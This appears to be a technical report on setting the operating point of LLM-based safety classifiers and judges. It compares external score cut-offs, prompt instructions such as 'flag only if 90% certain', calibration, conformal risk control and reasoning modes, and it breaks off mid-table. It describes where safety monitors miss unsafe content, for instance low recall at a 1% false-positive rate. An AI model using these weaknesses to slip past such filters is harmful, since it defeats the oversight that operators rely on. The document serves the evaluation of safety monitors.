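# Can natural-language instructions reliably set the operating point of LLM classifiers?

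## What an operating point is and two ways to set it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An operator can use one as a classifier by pasting a message into a prompt, asking whether the message is unsafe, and taking the "yes" or "no" answer as a decision. Companies use such classifiers as safety filters in front of chatbots and as judges that check another model's output or behavior.

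A classifier that screens messages makes two kinds of mistake: it flags harmless messages, and it lets unsafe ones through. The balance between these mistakes is its operating point. Engineers have traditionally set it by choosing a numerical cut-off. The classifier gives each message a score, and ordinary code flags the messages whose score reaches the cut-off. With a language model, the operator can instead write "be more cautious" or "flag only if you are at least 90% certain" in the prompt. This seems more convenient, but it may not control the balance the way a cut-off does.

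### Two error rates and the curve that joins them

Take a filter that screens 10,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe. An unsafe message that the filter flags is a true positive, and a harmless message that it flags is a false positive. Recall is the share of the unsafe messages that the filter flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the harmless messages that it flags. If the filter flags 84 of the 100 unsafe messages and 1,571 of the 9,900 harmless ones, it runs at a recall of 84% and an FPR of 16%, and that pair is its operating point. (The vocabulary varies by field. Physicians call recall sensitivity and report specificity, which is one minus the FPR. Psychologists speak of hits and false alarms.)

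Operators often also care about precision, the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe. Here it is 84 out of 1,655, or 5%. But precision depends on the traffic as well as the filter. On a test set where half the messages are unsafe, the same filter with the same two error rates has a precision of 84%. Recall and FPR do not change with the share of unsafe messages in this way, which is why they define the operating point.

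The best operating point depends on the task. *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (Yoon, Bulovic and Miller, 2025) contrasts screening, where missing a case is so harmful that many false positives are tolerable, with case-finding, where the user wants few false positives and will accept some missed cases. A classifier that outputs a score can serve both, because lowering the cut-off raises both recall and FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR at every cut-off. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

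Changing the instruction can therefore move the classifier along its curve or put it on a different curve. Neither recall nor accuracy alone is enough to distinguish these effects.

### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard model. Each case produces some amount of evidence, and the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Unsafe messages produce more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the distributions overlap, so any criterion will misclassify some messages.

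Suppose that both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and measure evidence from the midpoint between them. The harmless messages then centre on −d′/2 and the unsafe ones on +d′/2, where d′ is the distance between the two means. Put the criterion at c. Write H for recall, FA for the false positive rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations, so that z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.5) is 0. The share of each distribution above the criterion gives

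z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, recovers the two quantities from the observed rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Discrimination, d′, tells how well the classifier separates the classes wherever its cut-off lies. The criterion, c, tells where the cut-off lies, and a higher value means that the classifier flags less readily. With d′ fixed at 2, moving c alone produces the following on the stream of 10,000 messages:

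| c | Recall | FPR | Unsafe messages flagged (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 93 | 3,054 | 3% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 6.7% | 69 | 661 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 16 | 13 | 54% |

The classifier is equally able to separate harmless from unsafe messages in all five rows. Although its d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, it misses five unsafe messages in six when the cut-off is set to flag only one harmless message in a thousand. Moving the cut-off can't reduce the misses without adding false alarms, and rewording the instructions can't either unless the new wording raises d′.

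Language models can differ on one of these quantities without differing on the other. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared small open models on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an outside tool when it should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Balanced accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that Gemma needs to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

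The formulas' weakest assumption is that both distributions have the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answering factual questions, using the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence. If the spreads were equal, the ROC curve plotted in z units would have a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, and far below 1 in most. The task was to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, not safe messages from unsafe ones, but nothing suggests that safety scores have more equal spreads.

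When unsafe scores vary more than harmless ones, moving the cut-off can change the d′ given by the equal-variance formula even though the score distributions stay the same. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unsafe scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, which gives a zROC slope of about 0.6. Moving the cut-off from 1 to 2 raises the calculated d′ from 1.6 to 2.0. This looks like better discrimination, but the classifier is only flagging fewer items. In later experiments, a modest rise in d′ after a cautionary instruction is therefore weak evidence of better discrimination, and recall and FPR should always be checked as well.

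Small samples are a further difficulty because they can produce rates of 0 or 1, where z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the same formulas to models that refuse unsafe requests, counting refusals instead of flags. It uses the standard correction of adding half a case to each count, so zero false alarms among 20 harmless requests becomes a rate of 2.4%. Cost limited the study to 28 to 30 requests for each of its three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few requests, adding or removing one visibly changes d′ and c.

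The criterion that these formulas recover also reflects every other bias in the model's responses. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "no" meant acting, and found that in four of 16 models the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a bias toward the word "no". The other 12 favored not acting under both wordings.

### Which point to want

Costs decide where on the curve a classifier should sit. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless message and C_FN the cost of passing an unsafe one, and let p be the probability that the message at hand is unsafe. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP in expectation. Passing it costs p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the first figure is no larger than the second, which happens when p reaches

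p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version, in which correct decisions may carry costs too. Elkan points out that the result can run against common sense, since a bank may rationally decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the costs matters, as Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) also note in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, so doubling both leaves the cut-off unchanged. The cut-off is 0.1 if missing an unsafe message is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 if the reverse is true. An operator who writes "flag only if 90% certain" has in effect said that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, perhaps without meaning to.

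Medicine uses the same reasoning, with the benefit of treating the sick replacing C_FN and the harm of treating the healthy replacing C_FP. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for a physician who can also order a test. The physician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats above the upper one. A safety filter that can pass a message, block it or send it to a human reviewer likewise needs two thresholds.

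All this assumes that p is a calibrated probability, meaning that scores match observed frequencies. About 80% of the messages that score 0.8, for example, should be unsafe. Suppose an operator will tolerate nine false alarms for each unsafe message caught, and so sets the threshold at 0.1. If only 2% of the messages that score 0.1 are unsafe, flagging those messages produces 49 false alarms for each unsafe one caught, because the scores are miscalibrated even though the formula is correct.

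A classifier can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between cases. A filter that gives every one of the 10,000 messages a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it ranks no message above any other. Good ranking with poor calibration is more common and less serious. According to Elkan, naive Bayes classifiers, a simple older type, tend to give probabilities that are far too extreme, although they usually rank cases in the right order. Elkan recommends finding the cut-off for these classifiers by experiment, on data with known answers, instead of taking it from the formula. This works because a good ranking is enough to reach any point on the curve once the right cut-off is found.

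The probability that a message is unsafe also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of unsafe messages in the traffic. Elkan proves that when only the base rate changes, the correct new odds are the old odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old base-rate odds. Take the classifier with d′ = 2 and assume that it follows "flag only if 90% certain" exactly. On a test set where half the messages are unsafe, it flags 46% of the unsafe ones. On a stream where one message in a hundred is unsafe, it flags fewer than 1% of them, because the evidence is rarely strong enough to overcome odds of 99 to 1 against. An operator who wants a particular recall or FPR therefore has to ask for something else, and a model that sees one message at a time can't know the base rate unless the prompt supplies it.

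### A cut-off after the model and a sentence before it

An external threshold is a cut-off that code applies to the model's score after the model has finished. The score may come from the probabilities the model gives to the words "yes" and "no", or from a confidence the model writes out. The threshold cannot change the score or the ranking of messages. Any message that passes a high cut-off also passes every lower one, so the messages flagged at a high cut-off are always a subset of those flagged at a lower one, whether the model is good or bad.

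A plain "yes" or "no" already contains such a cut-off. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* that taking the likelier of the two words amounts to a cut-off of 0.5 on the share of probability that "yes" receives, a value nobody chose for the task. They asked MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, to identify chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. By default it identified none, so its recall and FPR were both 0. Yet its scores separated the two classes well, with an AUROC of 0.921, which is what a d′ of 2 implies. Moving the cut-off to 0.005, which they chose using separate labelled images, gave a recall of 94.5% and an FPR of 30.4%, close to the top row of the table above.

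External thresholds also have limits. Someone must obtain the score and find the right cut-off, and the score must take enough distinct values. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) describes an operator who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases but finds that no threshold selects 70%, because the model produces only a few different scores. The operator can then choose only among a few separate operating points. Rating scales in psychology have the same limit. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that a scale with four ratings yields three points on the ROC curve.

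An instructed threshold is a cut-off that the operator requests in the prompt, in words or as a number. The model processes this request together with the message it is classifying, so the request can change every internal step between reading and answering. There may be no fixed score to which the cut-off is applied.

Let s(m) be the log-odds of "yes" for message m under the plain prompt, and s(m) + δ(m) the log-odds with the instruction added. If δ is the same for every message, adding the instruction is equivalent to moving an external threshold by that amount. If δ differs between messages, their ranking can change, and the classifier may move to a different curve, better or worse.

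Laubrock (2026) found both patterns in *Represented but misread*. Laubrock asked six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and stated in the prompt what share of the texts was AI-written. In the base models, which had only learned to predict text, stating the share shifted the log-odds nearly uniformly across texts. In the post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants, the shift varied considerably from text to text. The ranking of the texts still mostly held, with the criterion c moving by 1.19 on average across 72 comparisons and d′ by 0.14. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and its prompt together, not of the model alone.

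Instructions can shift people's decision criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work showing that the definition of reasonable doubt in a judge's instructions changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. An operator who tells a model to "be more cautious" hopes for the same effect. Instructions also work on a model that returns only text, take almost no effort to write, and can express conditions that a single number cannot, such as a higher threshold for fiction than for chemistry. Yoon and colleagues got mixed results when they added a sentence on the relative seriousness of errors to the prompts of two small models.

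### Monotone, stable, transferable

An instruction that really sets the operating point should pass three tests.

Control by instruction should be monotone, meaning that a stricter request, one that demands more evidence before flagging, never yields more flags. A request to "be cautious" is ambiguous, because it can mean caution about letting harm through, which calls for more flags, or caution about accusing the innocent, which calls for fewer. Monotonicity can also hold for the total number of flags without holding for each item. Suppose a mild request flags 100 messages and a strict one flags 80, but 30 of the 80 were not among the original 100. The total fell, yet 30 messages were flagged only under the strict request, which cannot happen when an external threshold is applied to a fixed score. Item-by-item monotonicity matters to anyone who has to explain a decision to the person it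 affects. It needs careful testing, because a model that samples its answers at random can flag different messages on two runs of the same prompt.

The operating point should be stable. It should not move when the prompt is paraphrased, when the possible answers are listed in a different order, or when an unrelated exchange comes earlier in the conversation. One of Laubrock's base models, OLMo 2 7B, labelled 89% of a set of short chat messages as AI-written with the two options in one order and 0% with the options swapped. An external threshold does not guarantee stability either, because rewording the prompt can shift the scores while the threshold stays fixed.

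An instruction should also transfer, meaning the same words should give a similar operating point on another model or dataset. Models' default operating points give little reason to expect this. Dong and colleagues compared models on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive values mean reluctance to act, and two releases of Mistral-Small-24B of the same size scored +2.18 and −1.10. An instruction that corrects one is aimed in the wrong direction for the other. Numerical cut-offs transfer no better across tasks. With the same model and image collection, the best cut-off Wienholt and colleagues found was 0.005 for normal X-rays and 0.899 for spotting medical devices. When messages are harder to tell apart, d′ falls and no setting can keep both recall and FPR at their old values, so a fair test of transfer should require only that one of them, usually the FPR, stays close.

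An instruction can pass the monotonicity test and still miss the target. Suppose the operator of the earlier classifier with d′ = 2 wants an FPR of 1%. The classifier starts at c = 0, with an FPR of 16%, and adding a cautionary sentence to the prompt moves it to c = 0.5, where the FPR is 6.7%. This is a substantial change in the right direction, but it still leaves 661 false alarms in the stream of 10,000 messages, whereas an FPR of 1% would produce 99. With an external threshold, the operator can score a sample of harmless messages and set the cut-off just above the lowest 99% of the scores.

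The operator could tune the instruction in a similar way, by writing twenty versions, measuring each on labelled messages, and keeping the one that comes closest to 1%. This may well work, but it needs the same labelled data as setting the external threshold, and it offers at most twenty operating points.

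## Thresholds on token probabilities: what they guarantee and what they need

An external threshold can work with any score, but the most direct source of one is the set of probabilities that a language model computes just before it outputs its verdict. The model already computes these probabilities, so the score requires almost no extra computation, and it can take far more distinct values than a "yes" or "no".

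### Reading a score from the label words

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials gives the probability that each token comes next.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, describe a typical way of turning these probabilities into a score. Their prompt asks whether a text is safe or unsafe and requests an answer in a fixed format. The researchers then supply the opening of that answer themselves, up to the point where the label belongs, and read the logits for "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that position. The model never has to write anything. Suppose "Safe" has a probability of 0.78 and "Unsafe" 0.12, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing by the sum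 of the two labels removes the remainder:

score = P(Unsafe) / [P(Unsafe) + P(Safe)] = 0.12 / 0.90 = 0.13

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, which equals the log-odds of "Unsafe" against "Safe", here −1.9. Log-odds rank messages in the same order as the score but are safer to store, because rounding can make scores of 0.99999 and 0.9999999 identical, while their log-odds remain far apart.

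The procedure can fail when an interface returns only the most likely tokens, because one of the labels may not be among them. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which uses language models to decide what an agent's memory should admit, counts a record as a scoring error if neither label appears, instead of scoring it 0.5. If only one label appears, the score is usable but its exact value is unknown. This was the case for 84% to 99% of the scores from Gemma, an open model from Google. An audit that recovered the missing label's probability in 120 cases found a median of about one in ten billion. The paper considered scores this close to 0 and 1 unsuitable for tuning a cut-off, so it used whichever label Gemma gave the higher probability. Scores from Qwen, another open model, were spread out enough to tune a cut-off. Tuning was also necessary, because at the default cut-off Qwen admitted 96%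 to 99% of the records it should have rejected.

### Choosing the cut-off

To aim for a particular FPR, the operator collects messages known to be harmless and scores them with exactly the prompt that the filter will use. If there are n of them, the FPR at cut-off τ is a simple count:

FPR(τ) = (number of harmless messages with score ≥ τ) / n

With 1,000 harmless messages and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the operator sorts the scores and places the cut-off just above the eleventh highest, so that the filter flags ten. The operator needs unsafe messages only to measure recall at that cut-off.

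The FPR changes in steps as the cut-off rises, with a larger jump where several messages share a score, so interpolating between cut-offs can give badly wrong estimates. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined public code that had estimated error rates this way for guardrails based on text similarity. One classifier had a reported FPR of 50% at a cut-off of 0.5, but a direct count found 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%. Recounting changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 configurations checked.

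### Why order is certain and accuracy is not

Any message flagged at a higher cut-off would also be flagged at a lower one, so raising the cut-off can't increase recall or the FPR. An external threshold therefore passes the monotonicity test without the need for an experiment.

The argument doesn't depend on what the scores mean, so little follows from it. If the scores were random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a cut-off of 0.9 would flag about 10% of the harmless messages and 10% of the unsafe ones, and a cut-off of 0.99 would flag about 1% of each. The higher cut-off would flag fewer messages and the FPR would be on target, but the filter would be worthless because it would flag unsafe messages no more often than harmless ones.

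Real monitors show a milder version of this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, ran conversations through Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, and raised an alarm the first time the probability of the word "safe" fell below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off on labelled conversations to limit false alarms, and the false alarm rate stayed within that limit on new conversations. But the monitor's recall stayed below 80% on a collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. On a different dataset, with a classifier trained for that task, the same method reached close to 100% recall.

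Token probabilities also have to be informative about the errors being detected. In a second experiment, Schirmer and colleagues looked for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. When they allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, they caught more than 90% of the wrong ones using a separate model trained to check each step, but only about half using the probabilities that the solving model had given to its own words.

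### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

An operator who only wants a certain FPR can use the raw scores. An operator who wants to apply the cost formula and flag whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1 needs scores that match observed frequencies. Recalibration uses labelled examples to fit a map from raw scores to such probabilities.

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by one number, T, chosen to make the known labels as probable as possible. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.125. This corrects a model that is overconfident to the same degree everywhere, but not one that leans toward "unsafe", because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that temperature scaling cut the average gap between a safety classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 4.3%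 to 1.5%.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of harm, so it can correct almost any distortion that leaves the ranking intact. But it needs more data because it must estimate the height of each step, and neighboring scores that fall on the same step become ties.

Neither method has a fixed minimum number of labels. A few hundred may be enough to fit a single temperature, while isotonic regression probably needs thousands for the steps near a strict cut-off to be reliable. Both need unsafe and harmless examples. If these are not in roughly the same proportions as in real traffic, the operator must correct the resulting probabilities for the base rate, using Elkan's formula.

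Recalibration cannot improve the available operating points. Na (2026) notes in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the ranking, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Temperature scaling changes the threshold the operator has to set, but the same messages end up on each side of it.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a rule for choosing the cut-off that comes with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, state it for any error that can only shrink as a setting becomes more conservative. For false alarms it reduces to a small correction of the count above. If a cut-off flags k of the n harmless calibration messages, the operator may use it when

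(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target FPR. With 1,000 harmless messages and a target of 1%, k can be at most 9 instead of 10.

The extra 1 comes from counting the next harmless message along with the n that the operator already has. If the new message comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The filter flags it only if it lands in the top k + 1 places, so the chance of a flag is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). This bound assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration messages and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The scores don't have to be calibrated, normally distributed or useful.

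That assumption is stronger than it looks. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) points out that messages confirmed as harmless are not a random sample of harmless traffic, because an earlier filter, analyst or customer had to confirm them. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a filter can satisfy it by flagging almost nothing.

Bista and colleagues compared the methods on about 40,000 emails, aiming for an FPR of 1%. The choice of method hardly mattered with BERT, a small older language model that they had trained to spot unwanted email. The FPR was 0.8% with a plain cut-off or temperature scaling, 1.3% with isotonic regression, and 0.6% with the conformal rule, and recall was above 99% with all four. Claude Sonnet 4 gave its scores as text and used only 11 different values, and the first three methods all had an FPR of 4.0% with it. The conformal rule lowered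 this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The ranking of the emails stayed the same throughout, so the conformal rule had only picked a stricter cut-off from the few available.

The idea extends to two cut-offs with human review in between. In a worked example with simulated scores, MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* sets thresholds for a judge that detects made-up answers, requiring a precision of at least 80%. Thresholds that just met this requirement on the calibration data gave a precision of 80.6% on new data, with no answers sent for review. Adding a statistical margin raised precision to 87.3% and sent 8% of the answers to review. Both choices met the target in this example, but the margin lowers the risk of missing it on new data.

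The proof requires that errors never rise as the setting gets stricter. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this follows automatically when the decisions are nested, as the flags from a cut-off are. If an operator instead tunes the percentage in "flag only if you are X% certain", a harmless message that the model passes at 80% but flags at 90% breaks the condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can then miss its target by an arbitrarily large amount. Their repair uses, for each setting, the worst error at that setting or any stricter one, but it is useful only when the errors are already nearly monotone.

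Monotone errors are sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves the guarantee in two steps, showing that monotone errors make the choice of setting stable when one example changes, and that this stability implies the guarantee. A tuned instruction could therefore qualify if someone showed that the choice was stable. A cut-off needs no separate proof of stability because its errors are monotone.

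### How many harmless examples a 1% target needs

The operator needs at least 99 harmless messages to use the conformal rule, because 1/(n + 1) must not exceed 0.01 even when k is 0. With fewer, the rule cannot flag any message.

But 99 messages are too few to rely on, because the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With 99 messages and continuous scores, the cut-off is just above the highest score, and there is a 37% chance (0.99^99) that the true FPR still exceeds 1%.

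Neyman–Pearson classification, an older approach, limits that chance directly. The operator sorts the n harmless scores and considers the k-th smallest as the cut-off, flagging only what lies above it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the bound on the chance that the true FPR exceeds α:

v(k) = Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator takes the smallest k for which v(k) is below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. If even the highest score fails this test, the sample is too small. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the minimum sample size as log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up. At 95% confidence, an FPR limit of 1% requires at least 299 harmless messages, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995.

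More data makes the cut-off less conservative. But even with 1,000 harmless messages, the cut-off can flag only four of them if the operator wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The filter will then typically flag about 0.5% of new harmless messages, and it loses some recall by staying below the 1% limit.

Measuring an FPR precisely takes even more messages. If the true rate is 1%, the rate measured on a fresh sample of 1,000 harmless messages will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. Measuring it to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500. Bista and colleagues found a similar effect of sample size when they calibrated BERT repeatedly on random samples. The FPR averaged 0.6% at every sample size, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 messages and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 messages, and having a human review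 every decision until the operator has that many.

Harmless messages are usually plentiful, so many operators can easily meet this requirement. It is harder to meet for a new product with no traffic, or for a judge that checks rare kinds of behavior.

### When the interface returns only text

The methods described so far require access to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model has this access, but commercial providers decide whether to offer it, and many interfaces return only text. Yoon and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that closed models such as ChatGPT offered log probabilities but that nothing guaranteed they always would. An operator has to check whether the probabilities are available for a particular model, and check again when that model is replaced.

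One way around the problem is to ask the model to write its confidence down. Yoon and colleagues tried another, which needs only the ability to choose between two texts. They ran a tournament. Each text starts with a rating of about 1,000, and in each round the model sees pairs of texts and picks the one that more clearly belongs to the positive class. The ratings then change by the Elo formula from chess. If text A has rating a and text B has rating b, the expected chance that A wins is

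P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

and after the match A's rating rises by 32 × (1 − P) if it won or falls by 32 × P if it lost. A win between two equally rated texts moves each by 16 points. A win over a text rated 400 points lower moves each by only 3, since the result was expected. After enough rounds the ratings form a fine-grained score, and the operator can put a cut-off on it.

Yoon and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o-mini, on judging whether sentences are grammatical and whether abstracts support claims about clinical trials. The ranking stopped improving after 10 to 20 rounds, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.93. On grammar, Llama's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.67 with direct answers to 0.87 with the tournament and a well-placed cut-off, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.90 to 0.91. On the clinical claims, Llama's rose from 0.50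 to 0.67 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.70 to 0.75. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers picked the best round and cut-off on the same data they used for scoring.

Each round takes about as much computation as classifying every text once, so the whole tournament takes 10 to 20 times as much as plain classification. Ratings are also meaningful only relative to the other texts in the pool. That suits a researcher sorting a fixed archive, but a live filter would have to compare each incoming message with a set of reference messages before deciding, which is slow.

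### Reasoning before the verdict

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested whether this helps a classifier when false alarms must be rare. They used nine test sets for safety classification and six for detecting answers that a source text does not support. The models were all open and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had the models either give a label directly or reason first, and read the label probabilities the same way in both modes. For models that reason by default, they switched reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section.

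Their clearest case is a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. At the default cut-off of 0.5, reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but with reasoning it flagged 15.3% of harmless texts. When the researchers raised the cut-off until the FPR was at most 1%, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. The gap narrowed at looser settings. At an FPR of 5%, recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

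| Model and task | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained for safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think, safety | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), safety | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
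| Lynx-8B, unsupported answers | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, unsupported answers | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 56.0% |

Averaged over the test sets, recall at 1% FPR was lower with reasoning for every model on both tasks. Reasoning improved accuracy a lot for unsupported answers, where the model has to compare two texts, but little or not at all for safety.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to confidence. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the classification was wrong. To see why, they stopped the reasoning after each token and read the label probabilities. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless request rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A case counts as a false alarm only if its final score is high, so selecting these cases produces some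 of the rise.

Reasoning lowers recall at 1% FPR when it makes some harmless texts score as high as the highest-scoring unsafe ones, or higher. More extreme scores alone would not change recall if the order of the texts stayed the same. On HarmBench, one of the safety test sets, the trained Llama model with reasoning caught 89% of the harmful responses at its default cut-off. At an FPR of 1% it caught none, because the highest-scoring harmless responses ranked above every harmful one.

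Later work found similar results. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na compared a small classifier that outputs only a label with a published guard model that reasons first. At 1% FPR, the small classifier's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning model's was 10.1%. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guard for text and images were at 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off between them changes almost no decisions. None of these experiments includes a frontier model, and a stronger reasoner might make so few confident mistakes that the problem disappears. One result from Chegini and colleagues weakly supports this. On one set of medical questions, QwQ-32B with reasoning had a default FPR of only 2.4%, and its recall at 1% FPR was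 70.6%, against 26.6% without reasoning.

Their preferred remedy is to run the model both ways and average the two scores. On those medical questions the average reached 79.2%, better than either mode alone. On safety the benefit is doubtful. Averaging requires running both modes, yet across the five general-purpose models for which they report it, the average was within about three percentage points of the no-reasoning score, sometimes above and sometimes below.

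They also used the same prompt to compare token probabilities with confidence that the model writes out as a number from 0 to 100. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR was 30.6% with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. With reasoning, recall was 16.8% and 15.5%, respectively. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall, but the stated numbers were too coarse for a strict cut-off, and recall fell to zero on several test sets.

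### A certainty request on top of a cut-off

Chegini and colleagues also tested adding an instruction to the safety prompt: "Only output unsafe if you are at least X% certain", with X between 60 and 99. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, asking for 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction had less effect without reasoning.

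This experiment can't show that the instruction set a threshold. All four figures are recall at an FPR of 1%, and the researchers obtained that FPR by fitting a new external cut-off for each wording. If the instruction had only lowered the log-odds of "unsafe" by the same amount for every message, as a threshold does, the new cut-off would have cancelled the change and recall would have stayed the same. Recall rose, so the instruction must have changed how the model ranked the messages, and improved the ranking at this strict cut-off. We can't tell from these figures how many harmless messages QwQ-32B flagged when it followed the 90% request without an external cut-off.

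With reasoning, QwQ-32B scored 19.3%, 21.5% and 25.8% on ToxicChat under three prompts that contained no certainty request, so wording alone can change the score by several points. The 18.6-point gain is well beyond that, but QwQ-32B scored higher still, 49.7%, with the plain prompt and no reasoning.

An operator can use both tools together by first choosing the wording that ranks messages best, then fitting the cut-off to the scores that wording produces. Bista and colleagues advise rescoring the harmless examples after any change to the prompt, because a cut-off fitted under one wording carries no guarantee under another.

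## Confidence stated by the model as a score

When an interface returns only text, an operator can still get a score by asking the model for a verdict and a number, such as "unsafe, 85". Ordinary code then compares the number with a cut-off. This method combines the two described so far. Because the code applies the cut-off outside the model, raising it can never add a flag, provided that each message keeps the number it first received. But the wording of the prompt affects the numbers the model gives.

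A model's stated confidence usually needs to be converted into a probability that the message is unsafe before an operator applies a threshold. The stated number applies to the label the model chose, so "safe, 95" means a 5% probability that the message is unsafe. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* recommends always making this conversion, which requires no extra model calls. An operator who skips it and flags every message with a number above 90 will flag the messages that the model most confidently labeled safe.

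### Calibration, ranking and granularity

A stated score can be good in one respect and bad in another. Suppose a filter gives only four different scores to 1,000 harmless and 100 unsafe messages:

| Stated score | Harmless messages | Unsafe messages | FPR with the cut-off here | Recall with the cut-off here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 30 | 70 | 3% | 70% |
| 80 | 70 | 20 | 10% | 90% |
| 20 | 300 | 8 | 40% | 98% |
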